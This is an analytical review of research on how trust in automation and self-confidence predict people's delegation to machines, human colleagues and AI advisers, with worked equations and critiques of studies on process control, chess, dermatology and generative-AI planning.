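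A higher load could lead people to use automation to save effort, without changing their self-confidence, but the evidence for this is mixed. Harris and colleagues' participants reported a lower workload when the tracking was automatic. The aviators scored about one point higher on the task for every extra 10% of the time they used the automation, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept watching what they had handed over to the automation.

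Load therefore probably affects whether people turn the aid on or off, both by changing their self-confidence and independently of it. The effect through self-confidence is better explained, because people lost confidence as ships were added and less confident people used the aid more. The evidence for an independent effect is mainly one regression, and some of the effect it attributes to the number of ships may come from self-confidence that a single question failed to capture. A stronger test would give people false feedback about their scores, so that some felt capable with 28 ships and others felt incapable with 2. If use still rose with the number of ships among people with the same self-confidence and trust, load would have an effect that the rule leaves out.

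## Whether the rule holds when the partner is a person

The route planner, the warehouse alert and the ship-finding aid show how far the rule extends to other tasks, but in each case the partner was a machine. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared delegation to automation with delegation to a supposed colleague. Their two experiments used simulated process control, the kind of work the rule came from, so they provide evidence about other partners but not about other tasks.

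The reasoning behind the rule applies to a colleague as well as a machine, since either might run a pump better or worse than the operator would. But a colleague can also blame her for a bad batch and has his own opinion of her skill.

### One pump and two supposed partners

In the task Lee and See describe, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could delegate control of its pump. In one condition they delegated to an automatic controller. In the other they thought they were delegating to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump. Like Lee and Moray's operators, they had an on/off choice.

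Because the same controller played both parts, the "human" partner could not perform better or more erratically than the machine. Any difference in how participants delegated had to come from what they believed about the partner. Such beliefs can matter even when performance is identical. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that exactly reproduced their own performance.

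The deception also has drawbacks. The disguised controller couldn't respond to the operator's trust, whereas a real colleague might have noticed it and worked harder. Some participants may also have suspected a trick, and the effect on the results is hard to predict. If they treated the supposed colleague as a machine, the two conditions would look more alike than they should. If they weren't sure what they were rating, their trust ratings would be noisier and would predict their choices less well.

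### A weaker link between trust and delegation

In the first experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues found the same kind of relation between trust and delegation whether participants thought their partner was automated or human, but it was weaker when they thought the partner was human. Trust also developed in much the same way. According to Lee and See, it dropped quickly in both conditions when the partner's performance declined.

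This extends the trust half of the direction version to human partners. It doesn't settle the self-confidence half, because self-confidence might discourage people from delegating to a colleague as much as it does with a controller, or less. The difference version depends on how strong that effect is, because subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the two ratings equal weight. If trust had half as much weight with a human partner and self-confidence had the same weight as before, subtraction would no longer combine them correctly, though both ratings could still affect delegation in the expected directions.

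Operators may care just as much about a colleague's competence as a machine's, and the relation between trust and delegation could still be weaker for human partners if their ratings varied less, perhaps because people hesitate to give a colleague a low mark. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 for machines and ratings of human partners varied half as much, the correlation for human partners would be 0.28, even with the same effect for each extra point of trust. But trust dropped quickly in both conditions, which counts against this explanation because participants were evidently willing to mark down a colleague who performed badly.

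Trust in a person may also cover more than skill. Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the partner does), process (how it works) and purpose (what it is for). Between people, purpose includes loyalty and goodwill, which Lee and See consider the most central elements of trust. An operator may give a colleague a high trust rating because he seems honest, but still not want him to run her pump. If that explains the weaker relation, the difference should disappear when the experimenter asks the operator how well her partner will run the pump instead of how much she trusts him.

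### How the operator thinks she looks to her partner

The second experiment also examined how trustworthy participants thought they seemed to a human partner. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that this belief was crucial to how people allocated the work when the partner was supposedly human, but not when it was automation. People were more likely to delegate when they thought they seemed less trustworthy.

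A weaker effect of trust leaves the form of the rule alone, whereas this finding changes it. The difference is easiest to see by adding a term to the simplified version of Lee's equation:

$$U_t = a\,U_{t-1} + b\,(T_t - S_t) - c\,(W_t - 5) + B + e_t$$

Here $U$ is how much the operator delegates, $W$ is how trustworthy she thinks she seems to her partner (from 1 to 10), and $c$ is how strongly $W$ affects $U$. The 5 is an arbitrary midpoint. $c$ is zero when the partner is a machine.

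The earlier operator has no bias and rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5. With $a$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0.1, she settles at delegating 70% of the time. If working with a human partner halved $b$ to 0.05 and changed nothing else, she would settle at 60%. She would still divide the work evenly when the two ratings were equal, because halving $b$ doesn't move the switching point.

Now let $c$ be 0.05. If she thinks her colleague would rate her at 8, she gives him 45% of the work, although she trusts him two points more than she trusts herself. If she thinks he would rate her at 3, she gives him 70%. In the first case, her trust would have to exceed her self-confidence by three points before she divided the work evenly. With $b$ still at 0.1, a gap of one and a half points would have been enough, so her belief about his rating matters more when trust has less weight.

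Trust and self-confidence are forecasts of how well someone will run the pump, but perceived own trustworthiness is a belief about what somebody else thinks. A colleague can change that belief with a compliment or a frown without changing how well anyone does the job. Perceived trustworthiness also differs from the bias in Lee's equation, which is constant for each operator, because a person may feel respected by one colleague and doubted by another. The finding contradicts the switching-point version for human partners, since something besides the two ratings clearly matters. The direction and difference versions could both still hold.

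Perceived trustworthiness predicted delegation to a human partner but not to automation, which suggests that it was not just a stand-in for self-confidence. The two are likely to fall together, since an operator who has just burned a batch of juice will probably feel less sure of her skill and also suspect that her partner has noticed, and both should lead her to delegate. But a stand-in for self-confidence should have predicted delegation to automation as well. Perceived trustworthiness could still be a stand-in only if people took the question about it less seriously when they had no human partner to imagine.

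The second finding may help explain the first. Lee and See cite work by Julian Rotter, a psychologist who studied trust as a personality trait, showing that other people regard highly trusting individuals as more trustworthy. If such people know this about themselves, operators who trust their partner more will also tend to think that they themselves seem more trustworthy. Trusting the partner encourages delegation, but believing that one seems trustworthy discourages it, so an analysis that includes only trust will underestimate its effect. To take invented numbers, if $b$ were 0.1 and $W$ rose by half a point with each point of trust, trust would appear to have an effect of only 0.075. The effect would appear a quarter smaller with a human partner, even though operators gave trust the same weight.

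An operator who feels distrusted may hand over work to avoid failing in front of a partner who doubts her, or because she takes his doubts as evidence that she is worse at the job. An experimenter could separate these motives by not letting the partner know who ran the pump and when. This would remove the reason to delegate for an operator protecting her reputation, but not for one who believed her partner's doubts.

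Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people work together better when they judge accurately how others see them. This would help an operator who hands over work because she wrongly thinks her colleague has a low opinion of her. But knowing his opinion helps only to the extent that it is right. If he does underrate her, knowing that would not help, because the plant runs best when the more capable person controls the pump.

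### Sharing responsibility with a person or a machine

Lee and See adopt Lewandowsky and colleagues' explanation that an operator working with automation sees herself as ultimately responsible for the plant, while an operator working with a colleague sees the responsibility as shared. An operator who feels fully responsible has good reason to base her choice on whether the controller can cope. If she shares the responsibility, she may also consider what her colleague expects of her, and let him take over if she thinks he doubts her.

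This fits both findings, but people may share responsibility with machines too. Dzindolet and colleagues expect a person to feel less responsible for the outcome when working with automation than without it. They borrow the idea from research on social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In one experiment they cite, Harkins and Petty (1982) asked people to think of uses for an object, alone or in groups of nine. Group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob. With the harder object, they presumably felt the group needed their ideas. By the same logic, an operator might try less hard when working with an automatic controller she thinks is better than she is.

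Wiczorek and Meyer's teamwork explanation also assumes that people share responsibility with an inspection aid. If so, human and machine partners differ only in degree. Dzindolet and colleagues give one reason they might differ. When a person works with a machine, it is usually easy to tell which of them did what, and people loaf less when others can identify their contribution.

The coupon experiments provide some data on how people feel about relying on a person, because some students had a previous participant as their aid instead of a computer program. Among students with a human aid, 24 (44%) cited something like a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid.

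The students' answers don't refute the shared-responsibility explanation, although one might have expected the opposite answers if people hand over responsibility more readily to a person. The students were choosing how to earn a reward, while responsibility for a plant includes taking the blame when something goes wrong. People may feel it is unfair to collect coupons for another student's work, yet find it quite natural to let a colleague share the blame for a bad batch. The answers do suggest another reason why trust might predict less with human partners, which is that people also worry about being fair to them.

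In a direct test, researchers would tell half the operators that they alone are responsible for the plant's output, and the other half that they share responsibility with their partner. In each half, some operators would work with a supposedly human partner and others with an automatic one. If responsibility explains the difference between partners, then among operators who are solely responsible, trust should predict delegation to a human partner as strongly as it predicts delegation to an automatic one.

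### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

Dzindolet and colleagues define *perceived utility* as the result of comparing an aid's apparent reliability with one's own. The definition does not distinguish human from automated aids, so people should prefer whichever aid seems more reliable.

Students in the soldier-detection task expected a previous participant to make about 46 errors in 200 photographs (77% accuracy) and the automated aid to make about 14 (93%). Given these expectations, they should have turned down the aid less often than the person.

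Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, report three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students spoke more favourably of automated aids than of human ones, but were more likely to underuse the automated aids. They also tended to rely on themselves, much as participants in the route-planning experiment tended to favour manual mode. The greater underuse of automated aids is all the more surprising because students with human aids more often mentioned a moral obligation to rely on themselves.

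Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because people have a "perfect automation" schema, an assumption that machines hardly ever make mistakes. They expect mistakes from other people, so only a machine's mistake violates their expectations.

Violated expectations alone don't explain why a student would come to prefer the person, though. Suppose both aids are wrong on 30 photographs, and she revises her estimate for each to halfway between the errors she expected and the errors she saw. She now expects 22 errors from the program and 38 from the person, so she still expects the program to do better. Her opinion of the program has to fall further than its errors justify before she prefers the person.

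Her forecast could fall that far if she thinks that machines either work or don't. Before the task, for example, she might see an 88% chance that the program works and would be right 99% of the time, and a 12% chance that it is broken and would be right only half the time. Her forecast is then 93%, the same as the students'. If the program makes four errors in its first 20 photographs, which would be very unlikely if it worked, Bayes' rule implies that she should be 94% sure it is broken. Her forecast drops to 53%, although the program has been right 80% of the time. She would have expected slightly more than four errors from a person.

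On this account the rule could still hold if researchers measured trust after the errors rather than before. A student who thought the program was broken would be right to prefer her own judgement. The account does not explain as well why 81% of the students who learned the error totals before choosing how to be paid still turned down a far superior aid. The ten paid trials probably came from the 200 they had already completed. If so, the program had already made its decisions, and doubts about whether it would keep working were no reason to refuse payment based on them.

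The timing of advice may matter as much as its source. In the coupon experiments, the aid's answer came last. In other work by Dzindolet and colleagues, an automated aid's answer came first, and students were wrong on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong, against 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to rely too much on the aid, but someone who made ideal use of an imperfect aid would also be wrong more often when the aid was wrong. The researchers expected a human aid's answer to sway people in the same way if it came first.

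### Directions by phone or on a screen

Drivers also expect more from a machine than from a person. In *The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness and Trust* (Ma, 2006), 20 people drove through a simulated suburb. Some followed directions from a person on a mobile phone, and others from an in-car system with its own screen. The directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate on different trips. In a control condition, drivers used a map while the person or system distracted them with a telemarketing survey.

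Before driving, people trusted the automated aid more and expected it to make fewer errors. Their trust fell as the directions got worse, and it fell more sharply for the automated aid, as the perfect-automation idea would predict. But the difference in decline was not statistically significant. With about ten drivers for each aid, the experiment had about a 60% chance of missing even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), so it offers little evidence either way.

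The design also doesn't separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the device. A driver can listen to a phone call while watching the road, but she has to look away to read a screen. In a separate motorway drive, Ma found that the source of the directions affected how well people drove, but the device could have caused this rather than who was giving the directions. Lewandowsky and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having one controller play both partners.

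Drivers had to follow the directions they received, so the study measured trust but didn't test whether trust leads people to hand over a task. If larger studies confirmed that trust in machines starts higher and falls faster than trust in people, the rule would predict that people hand work to a machine more readily than to a colleague, and take it back sooner after the same mistakes. The pump experiments don't clearly support this difference in trust, since trust fell quickly with both partners.

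How much people forgive a human partner may depend on who they think the partner is. The students who expected 46 errors were thinking of another participant in the same experiment, who probably had no more training than they did. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, even when they know nothing about the individual. People might at first trust a colleague in such a role as much as a machine, and lose that trust just as fast.

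## Which rating predicts reliance on AI advisers

A single AI chatbot can correct a sentence, plan a holiday and answer a question about a photograph. Both the chatbot and the person using it may be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, so trust and self-confidence can differ from one request to the next. Researchers disagree about which of the two has more influence on whether people rely on the AI. Lee and Moray asked about trust, but many researchers instead ask about "confidence in the AI", or how likely it is to be right.

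### Advice that comes after a first answer

The case for self-confidence as the better predictor comes largely from a chess experiment. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the best next move with help from an AI system. Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), covers 100 players who each solved 30 puzzles. Players chose a move alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers tracked their confidence in themselves and in the AI from puzzle to puzzle.

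Chong and colleagues reported that players' self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted its suggestions. They found this even though the AI's accuracy for some players rose from 20% on the first 20 puzzles to 80% on the last 10, which gave those players good reason to change their minds about it.

One possible reason is that a player who has just worked through a position knows whether her move was obvious or a guess, but knows much less about whether the AI's particular suggestion is good. Her self-confidence may therefore be a better guide than her opinion of the AI when she decides whether to keep her move or take the suggestion.

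*Algorithm, expert, or both?*, a later advice study, also found that self-confidence matters. Each extra point of initial confidence on a 100-point scale reduced the chance that people changed their decision by 0.49 percentage points. But this result doesn't compare self-confidence with trust, so it supports only the part of the chess finding about self-confidence.

Among doctors, trust predicted reliance, though weakly. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists placed a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malignant"), saw where the AI placed its own, and could then move theirs. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

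$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{second answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A dermatologist who starts at 70, sees the AI's answer of 83 and moves to 76.5 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Few dermatologists moved that far. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, she ended with the right answer only 10% of the time. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

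Dermatologists who trusted the AI more gave its advice more weight, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variance. They rated their trust after finishing all 24 pictures, so some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the AI. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less.

The evidence on self-confidence is harder to interpret. Küper and colleagues counted a first answer as confident if the slider was within 20 points of either end, rather than asking for a rating. Confidence measured this way did not change the effect of trust on reliance. In a master's dissertation, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to improve Decision Making*, Fortuin (2022) had found that the role of trust varied with self-confidence.

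However, the trust versus self-confidence rule can hold even if confidence doesn't change the effect of trust. If reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, one more point of trust has the same effect on a confident dermatologist as on an unsure one. The rule does require confident dermatologists to rely on the AI less than unsure ones who trust it equally. The published figures provide little evidence on this. Küper and colleagues write that trust, confidence and their combination explained 25% of the variance in reliance, but the test statistic they give implies about 8%. In that case, confidence and its combination with trust account for only about two percentage points.

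### Handing the whole answer to an AI

The clearest test of the rule with an AI partner involved delegation rather than advice. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans worked through ten questions in each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. On each question, they chose either to answer it themselves or to let the AI answer, an on/off choice like the one in Lee and Moray's plant.

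The AI's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trip questions and 90% of the picture questions. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered for themselves. Participants who distrusted the AI therefore kept getting evidence of its accuracy.

Participants rated how likely the AI was to be right on the next question, and how confident they were that they could do the task correctly, both from 0 to 100. They gave these ratings before each choice, so the choice could not influence the ratings used to predict it. With both ratings in one model, the results were

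$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.92\,T - 1.54\,S$$

where $p$ is the probability of delegating, $T$ is belief in the AI and $S$ is self-confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constant $c$ stands for everything else in the model, such as the task. Consider a participant who delegates half the time. If her belief in the AI rises by 20 points, the equation predicts that she will delegate 59% of the time. If her self-confidence rises by 20 points instead, she will delegate 42% of the time. If both rise by 20, the changes nearly cancel out, and she delegates 52% of the time.

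That is close to what the difference version of the rule requires. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people delegate mainly according to their beliefs about the AI. They write in their introduction that self-confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for those beliefs, but in their model it did (p < 0.001). The two effects differ by only 0.38, barely more than the standard error of either one, so the data don't clearly show that belief in the AI matters more.

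Each rating also predicted delegation better when the other was in the model. The effect of self-confidence was −1.12 on its own and −1.54 with the rating of the AI included. This would happen if people who rated the AI highly also tended to rate themselves highly, as they did in the face-matching experiment.

Self-confidence did not significantly predict participants' first choice in each task, which they made before receiving any feedback. The estimate was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.62, which is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the one in the full data. The model also did not include belief in the AI as a predictor. This result therefore does not show that people ignore self-confidence until they have some experience of the task.

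The switching-point version does much worse. Suppose a participant delegates half the time when her two ratings are equal. If she rates the AI 50 points above herself, the equation predicts that she will delegate about 70% of the time, whereas the switching-point version predicts that she always will. Differences in how people use the scales probably explain some of the shortfall, but a participant who reports a 50-point gap almost certainly thinks the AI is better than she is.

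Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who had just finished the task in which it was 90% accurate began the next one with expectations of the AI about five points higher than those who had just finished the 30% task. Biswas and colleagues randomized the order of the tasks, so experience with the AI probably caused this difference. If people choose by comparing their trust in the AI with their self-confidence, those who have seen it do well with pictures will give it more grammar questions than its accuracy on grammar warrants.

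### Asking for help and copying it

Using generative AI often falls between delegating a task and taking advice on it, because people can ask for a draft and then use all, some or none of it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured the decision to ask for a draft separately from the decision about how much of it to use. In their first experiment, 200 people planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, they could press a button to see a plan that ChatGPT had written in advance. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

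Before each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The AI score combined confidence in the AI's information with confidence in working with it, because participants answered the two questions very similarly. The score therefore also reflects, to a small degree, how skilled participants think they are with chatbots.

Participants asked for the AI's plan in 81% of events. Both ratings predicted whether they asked, almost equally strongly but in opposite directions. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI increased the log-odds of asking by 1.64, and the same rise in self-confidence reduced them by 1.68. For someone with an 81% chance of asking, the first change would raise that chance to 96% and the second would lower it to 44%. Colombatto and colleagues found no sign that either rating changed the effect of the other, which again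 fits a rule that subtracts self-confidence from trust.

The researchers scored how closely people's plans resembled the AI's, from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans people wrote after getting the AI's plan scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of those written without asking for it. Among people who had the AI's plan, similarity rose by 0.02 with each standard deviation of confidence in the AI and fell by 0.03 with each standard deviation of self-confidence. Both effects were statistically significant and in the direction the rule predicts, but small.

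This comparison is useful because the same people gave the same ratings before both decisions. The ratings strongly predicted whether someone would ask for the AI's plan, but only weakly predicted how much of it they would use. Some of this difference is probably artificial, because only people who asked for the plan could copy it, so those with the most self-confidence and the least trust were largely missing from the second analysis. But reading the plan also gives people a better basis for deciding how much to use than their earlier forecast of its quality.

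Many people did not read the AI's plan closely. The researchers had removed one important step from each plan, and only 15% of the people who asked for help put it back, while 30% of those who worked alone included it.

The rule therefore holds better when people decide whether to hand a task to an AI or ask for its help than when they decide what to do with its advice. In both experiments on the first kind of decision, trust and self-confidence had opposite effects of similar size. Advice studies more often find a clear effect of only one rating, such as self-confidence in the chess experiment and trust among the dermatologists. In Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task, self-confidence did not predict use of the aid. The face-matching experiment is an exception, because both ratings predicted how much people gained from advice.

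Better measurement explains some of the advantage. Biswas and colleagues had participants rate both partners on the same scale before every choice, whereas the dermatologists rated their trust only once, at the end. But measurement doesn't explain the chess result, because Chong and colleagues also tracked both kinds of confidence from trial to trial.

It is less certain that the rule applies to AI agents, which take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) argues that someone who uses an agent must judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. A person might think that an agent writes better emails than she does and still refuse to let it send one. Neither her trust in its writing nor her confidence in her own would predict that refusal. In the delegation experiment, a wrong answer from the AI cost participants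 at most part of a small bonus.

### Confidence and effort at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited survey of office work, also includes both ratings. (This is Hao-Ping Lee, not the John Lee of the pasteurization experiments.) In the survey, 319 people who use generative AI at work gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically, for instance by checking a fact or the tone of an email, and whether the AI had made that thinking easier or harder.

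Respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. This fits the direction version of the rule if less thinking means more reliance. But the survey measured reported thinking and effort, not whether people chose to use AI. Respondents had used AI in all 936 examples, so the data leave out the cases the rule is about, in which people do a task themselves because they think they can do it better than the AI.

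Thinking less also differs from relying more because, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone may use an AI's text unchanged after considering it carefully. A confident lawyer might accept all of an AI's draft contract after checking every line, while a nervous one might accept it unread. Both have relied on the AI equally, but only the first would report much critical thinking. Confident people may also notice more of their own thinking, or like to report more of it.

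A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), measured how comfortable people were with delegating to AI before they began a work session. Those who were more comfortable finished much more confident in the result (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

One participant in that study, a designer working outside her field, had little trust in AI and little skill at the task. She relied on the AI because she had to, and produced a notebook that was 63% complete, but rated her success and her confidence at 1 out of 5. Subtracting self-confidence from trust can give her the same score as someone with high levels of both. Perhaps the two would delegate equally often, but they would not feel the same about it, and the designer might well refuse the task if her job allowed it.

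### When self-confidence follows the AI's

The rule compares people's trust in an AI with their self-confidence, and the comparison is easiest to interpret if the AI can change their trust in it without changing their self-confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that it may change both. Their 270 participants used details such as age, occupation and education to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and gave their confidence in each guess as a percentage.

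In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' average self-confidence moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to that figure when they worked with the AI, and most of the change remained when they worked alone again. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. The result was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it while they watched.

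An invented example shows how this could affect the rule. Two people are each right 64% of the time. Both expect the AI, which displays 80% confidence, to be right 80% of the time. One thinks she is right 70% of the time, and the other 90%. After they work with the AI, each person's self-confidence moves halfway to 80%.

| | Skill | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
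| First person, before | 64 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| First person, after | 64 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Second person, before | 64 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| Second person, after | 64 | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The AI is 16 points better than either person throughout, but by their own ratings, the first now has less reason to rely on it than before and the second has more. If trust equals the AI's displayed confidence $C$, and self-confidence $S$ moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it, the difference between trust and self-confidence goes from $C - S$ to $(1-w)(C-S)$. This difference gets closer to zero whether it starts positive or negative, so people find it harder to tell which partner is better.

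In the middle stage of Li and colleagues' study, 201 of the 270 participants were, like the first person, overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among participants who received advice, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right (r = 0.34).

But the effect on any single choice is probably small. If confidence varied as much in the whole sample as it did among people with an AI adviser, the average shift was about two percentage points. With the weights from the delegation experiment, a shift of that size would change the probability of delegating by less than one percentage point.

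The AI's confidence also may not have caused the shift. All the participants saw an AI with the same average confidence, and none did the middle stage without it. Practice might have made people surer of themselves and their ratings less extreme, which would also have brought most of them closer to 80%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) overstates the evidence by citing the experiment as proof that a highly confident AI raises people's self-confidence. The experiment did not include a less confident AI for comparison, and some people's confidence fell.

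Feedback weakened the effect. Participants who learned after each guess whether they were right shifted their confidence less towards the AI's, and by the final stage it was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. People who can see how well they are doing have less need to base their confidence on the AI's.

Two other recent experiments measured people's confidence in decisions they made with help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people judging sports matches were more confident when they had extra information, and slightly more so if it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. But someone who follows a more certain adviser has good reason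 to be surer of the answer without thinking any better of her own ability.

The best control comes from Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, which randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with or without the AI's advice. Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Average self-confidence did not differ between the groups in the researchers' figures (p = 0.999), although they conclude that the advice raised it. The advice slightly raised the final self-confidence of people who started with little and slightly lowered it for those who started with a lot. On the next event, which everyone planned alone, neither confidence in the AI nor self-confidence differed significantly between the groups.

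An AI can also change people's self-confidence by affecting how well they perform. Li and colleagues note that players in the chess experiment lost self-confidence when the AI got worse, because its bad advice led them into more mistakes and they saw the results. Under the rule, people should stop using a failing AI as their trust in it falls. But if they blame themselves for some of its errors, their self-confidence falls too, and they may keep following its advice for longer.

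## How strong the original effect was and how well it was measured

John Lee's time-series model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the automatic controllers, equivalent to a correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 between predicted and actual use. Simple correlations between trust and use are mostly far lower. Patton lists correlations of −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Taken literally, these mean that operators who trusted the automation more used it slightly less. She also lists −0.16 and 0.71 for two experiments that Muir and Moray ran on a similar plant in the 1980s and published in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*.

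Some of this disagreement could easily be due to chance. Lee and Moray had 18 operators, and a correlation of −0.23 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.63 to 0.27. Muir and Moray had six operators in each experiment, so even their correlation of 0.71 is compatible with anything from −0.24 to 0.97. Lee's percentages also come from a later experiment than the 1992 correlations, and in that experiment he measured self-confidence as well as trust. But the percentages and correlations could differ even in large samples, because they measure different things.

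### What the large percentages include

Lee's percentages include the contributions of past use and personal bias, and past use alone can produce a high percentage. Suppose an operator ignores her trust and self-confidence and changes mode at random on one trial in ten. Her use on consecutive trials then correlates at 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so a model that predicts her use only from the previous trial explains 64% of the variance. If she changes mode on one trial in 20, it explains 81%. These rates are plausible because operators in the experiments rarely moved a controller out of the mode they had chosen.

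Personal biases can do the same. If half the operators always use manual control and the other half always use automatic, a constant for each operator explains all the variation in their choices, leaving none for the ratings to explain.

The ratings may still have mattered in Lee's data. A more informative figure would be how much worse the model fits without trust minus self-confidence, preferably on trials not used to estimate the model. Lee's repetition of the experiment with different faults is somewhat reassuring, although past use would presumably have helped the model there too.

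### Following one person and comparing several

A correlation across people measures whether those who trust a machine more than others do also use it more. The trust versus self-confidence rule is mainly about whether a given person changes her use of the machine when her own ratings of trust and self-confidence change. Either pattern can occur without the other.

In the invented example below, four operators each complete four trials. Each operator's self-confidence stays the same throughout. She uses automatic control when her trust in it is higher than her self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

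| Operator | Trust on the four trials | Self-confidence | Average trust | Trials in automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 75% |
| D | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 25% |

All four operators follow the strongest version of the rule without exception, and trust and use correlate at 0.77 within each operator. Across operators, average trust and average use correlate at exactly zero. Operator D trusts the automation most but trusts herself even more, so she uses it no more than operator A does. Pooling all 16 trials without separating them by operator gives a correlation of 0.30.

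Subtracting self-confidence from trust makes the comparison between people work here, because the average difference is −1 for A and D and +1 for B and C. But this depends on everyone using the rating scales in the same way. If B and C rated their self-confidence two points higher than A and D would for the same belief in their own ability, all four would average −1, and we could not tell them apart by the difference score either.

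Patton's review lists a correlation of −0.16 for Muir and Moray's study, but their own summary reports a "high positive correlation" between trust and use. They wrote that operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The results may differ because Patton describes the correlations in her review as comparisons between people, while Muir and Moray's operators worked with pumps of varying quality, so the same person could trust one pump and distrust another.

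Experiments that change a machine's reliability also suggest that trust and use can change together even when people's ratings predict little. In the published version of the review, Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised both trust ratings and reliance, although trust rose twice as fast. But people might be responding directly to the reliability rather than to their trust in the machine.

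Studies that follow the same people over several trials do not always find a link between trust and use. Ranes and colleagues varied the automation's reliability between 70% and 90% across each aviator's four trials, but trust ratings after each trial did not predict use. Four trials per person gave them little chance of detecting a change within a person, but Lee's results also leave it uncertain whether the link is strong.

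### How much the average correlation can tell

Patton's review covers 25 correlations between trust and reliance. She reports a weighted average of 0.15, but gives averages of 0.13 and 0.11 elsewhere in the dissertation. The 0.15 is the unweighted average of the correlations she lists, and weighting them by the number of participants gives 0.17. These differences hardly matter for her conclusion, since with any of these averages trust would account for between 1% and 3% of the variation in reliance.

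The weighted average depends heavily on a single 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, which supplies five of the 25 correlations and half of the total weight. Two of the five are based on 360 people and three on 120, so the same people may be counted twice. Without that paper, the weighted average falls to 0.10.

Only six of the correlations are about turning automation on, the kind of choice for which Lee and Moray proposed the rule. The rest are about agreeing with alerts or other advice. The six come from just 53 people, and three of them come from Lee and Moray's 18 operators. The weighted average of the six is 0.04 if each of those three counts in full, and 0.20 if the 18 operators count only once. This is too little data to tell whether trust matters more or less for on/off choices than for advice.

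Patton could include only papers that reported a correlation, and researchers are more likely to report the significant ones. She notes that Wiczorek and Meyer gave a figure for the link between trust and accepting all-clears but none for the non-significant link between trust and obeying alarms. Gaps like that would make the average too high. But participants in an experiment often all work with the same machine, so much of the difference in their trust ratings may reflect how they use the scale rather than anything they have noticed about the machine. That would make the average too low.

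Trust may also show in how closely people watch the automation, not just in whether they use it. Patton separately averaged three correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation or what it was doing, and found −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. That average rests on only 41 people, but Lee found the same tendency, as did Muir and Moray. An operator who doubts a controller can leave it running and watch it, and a measure of use would not detect her distrust.

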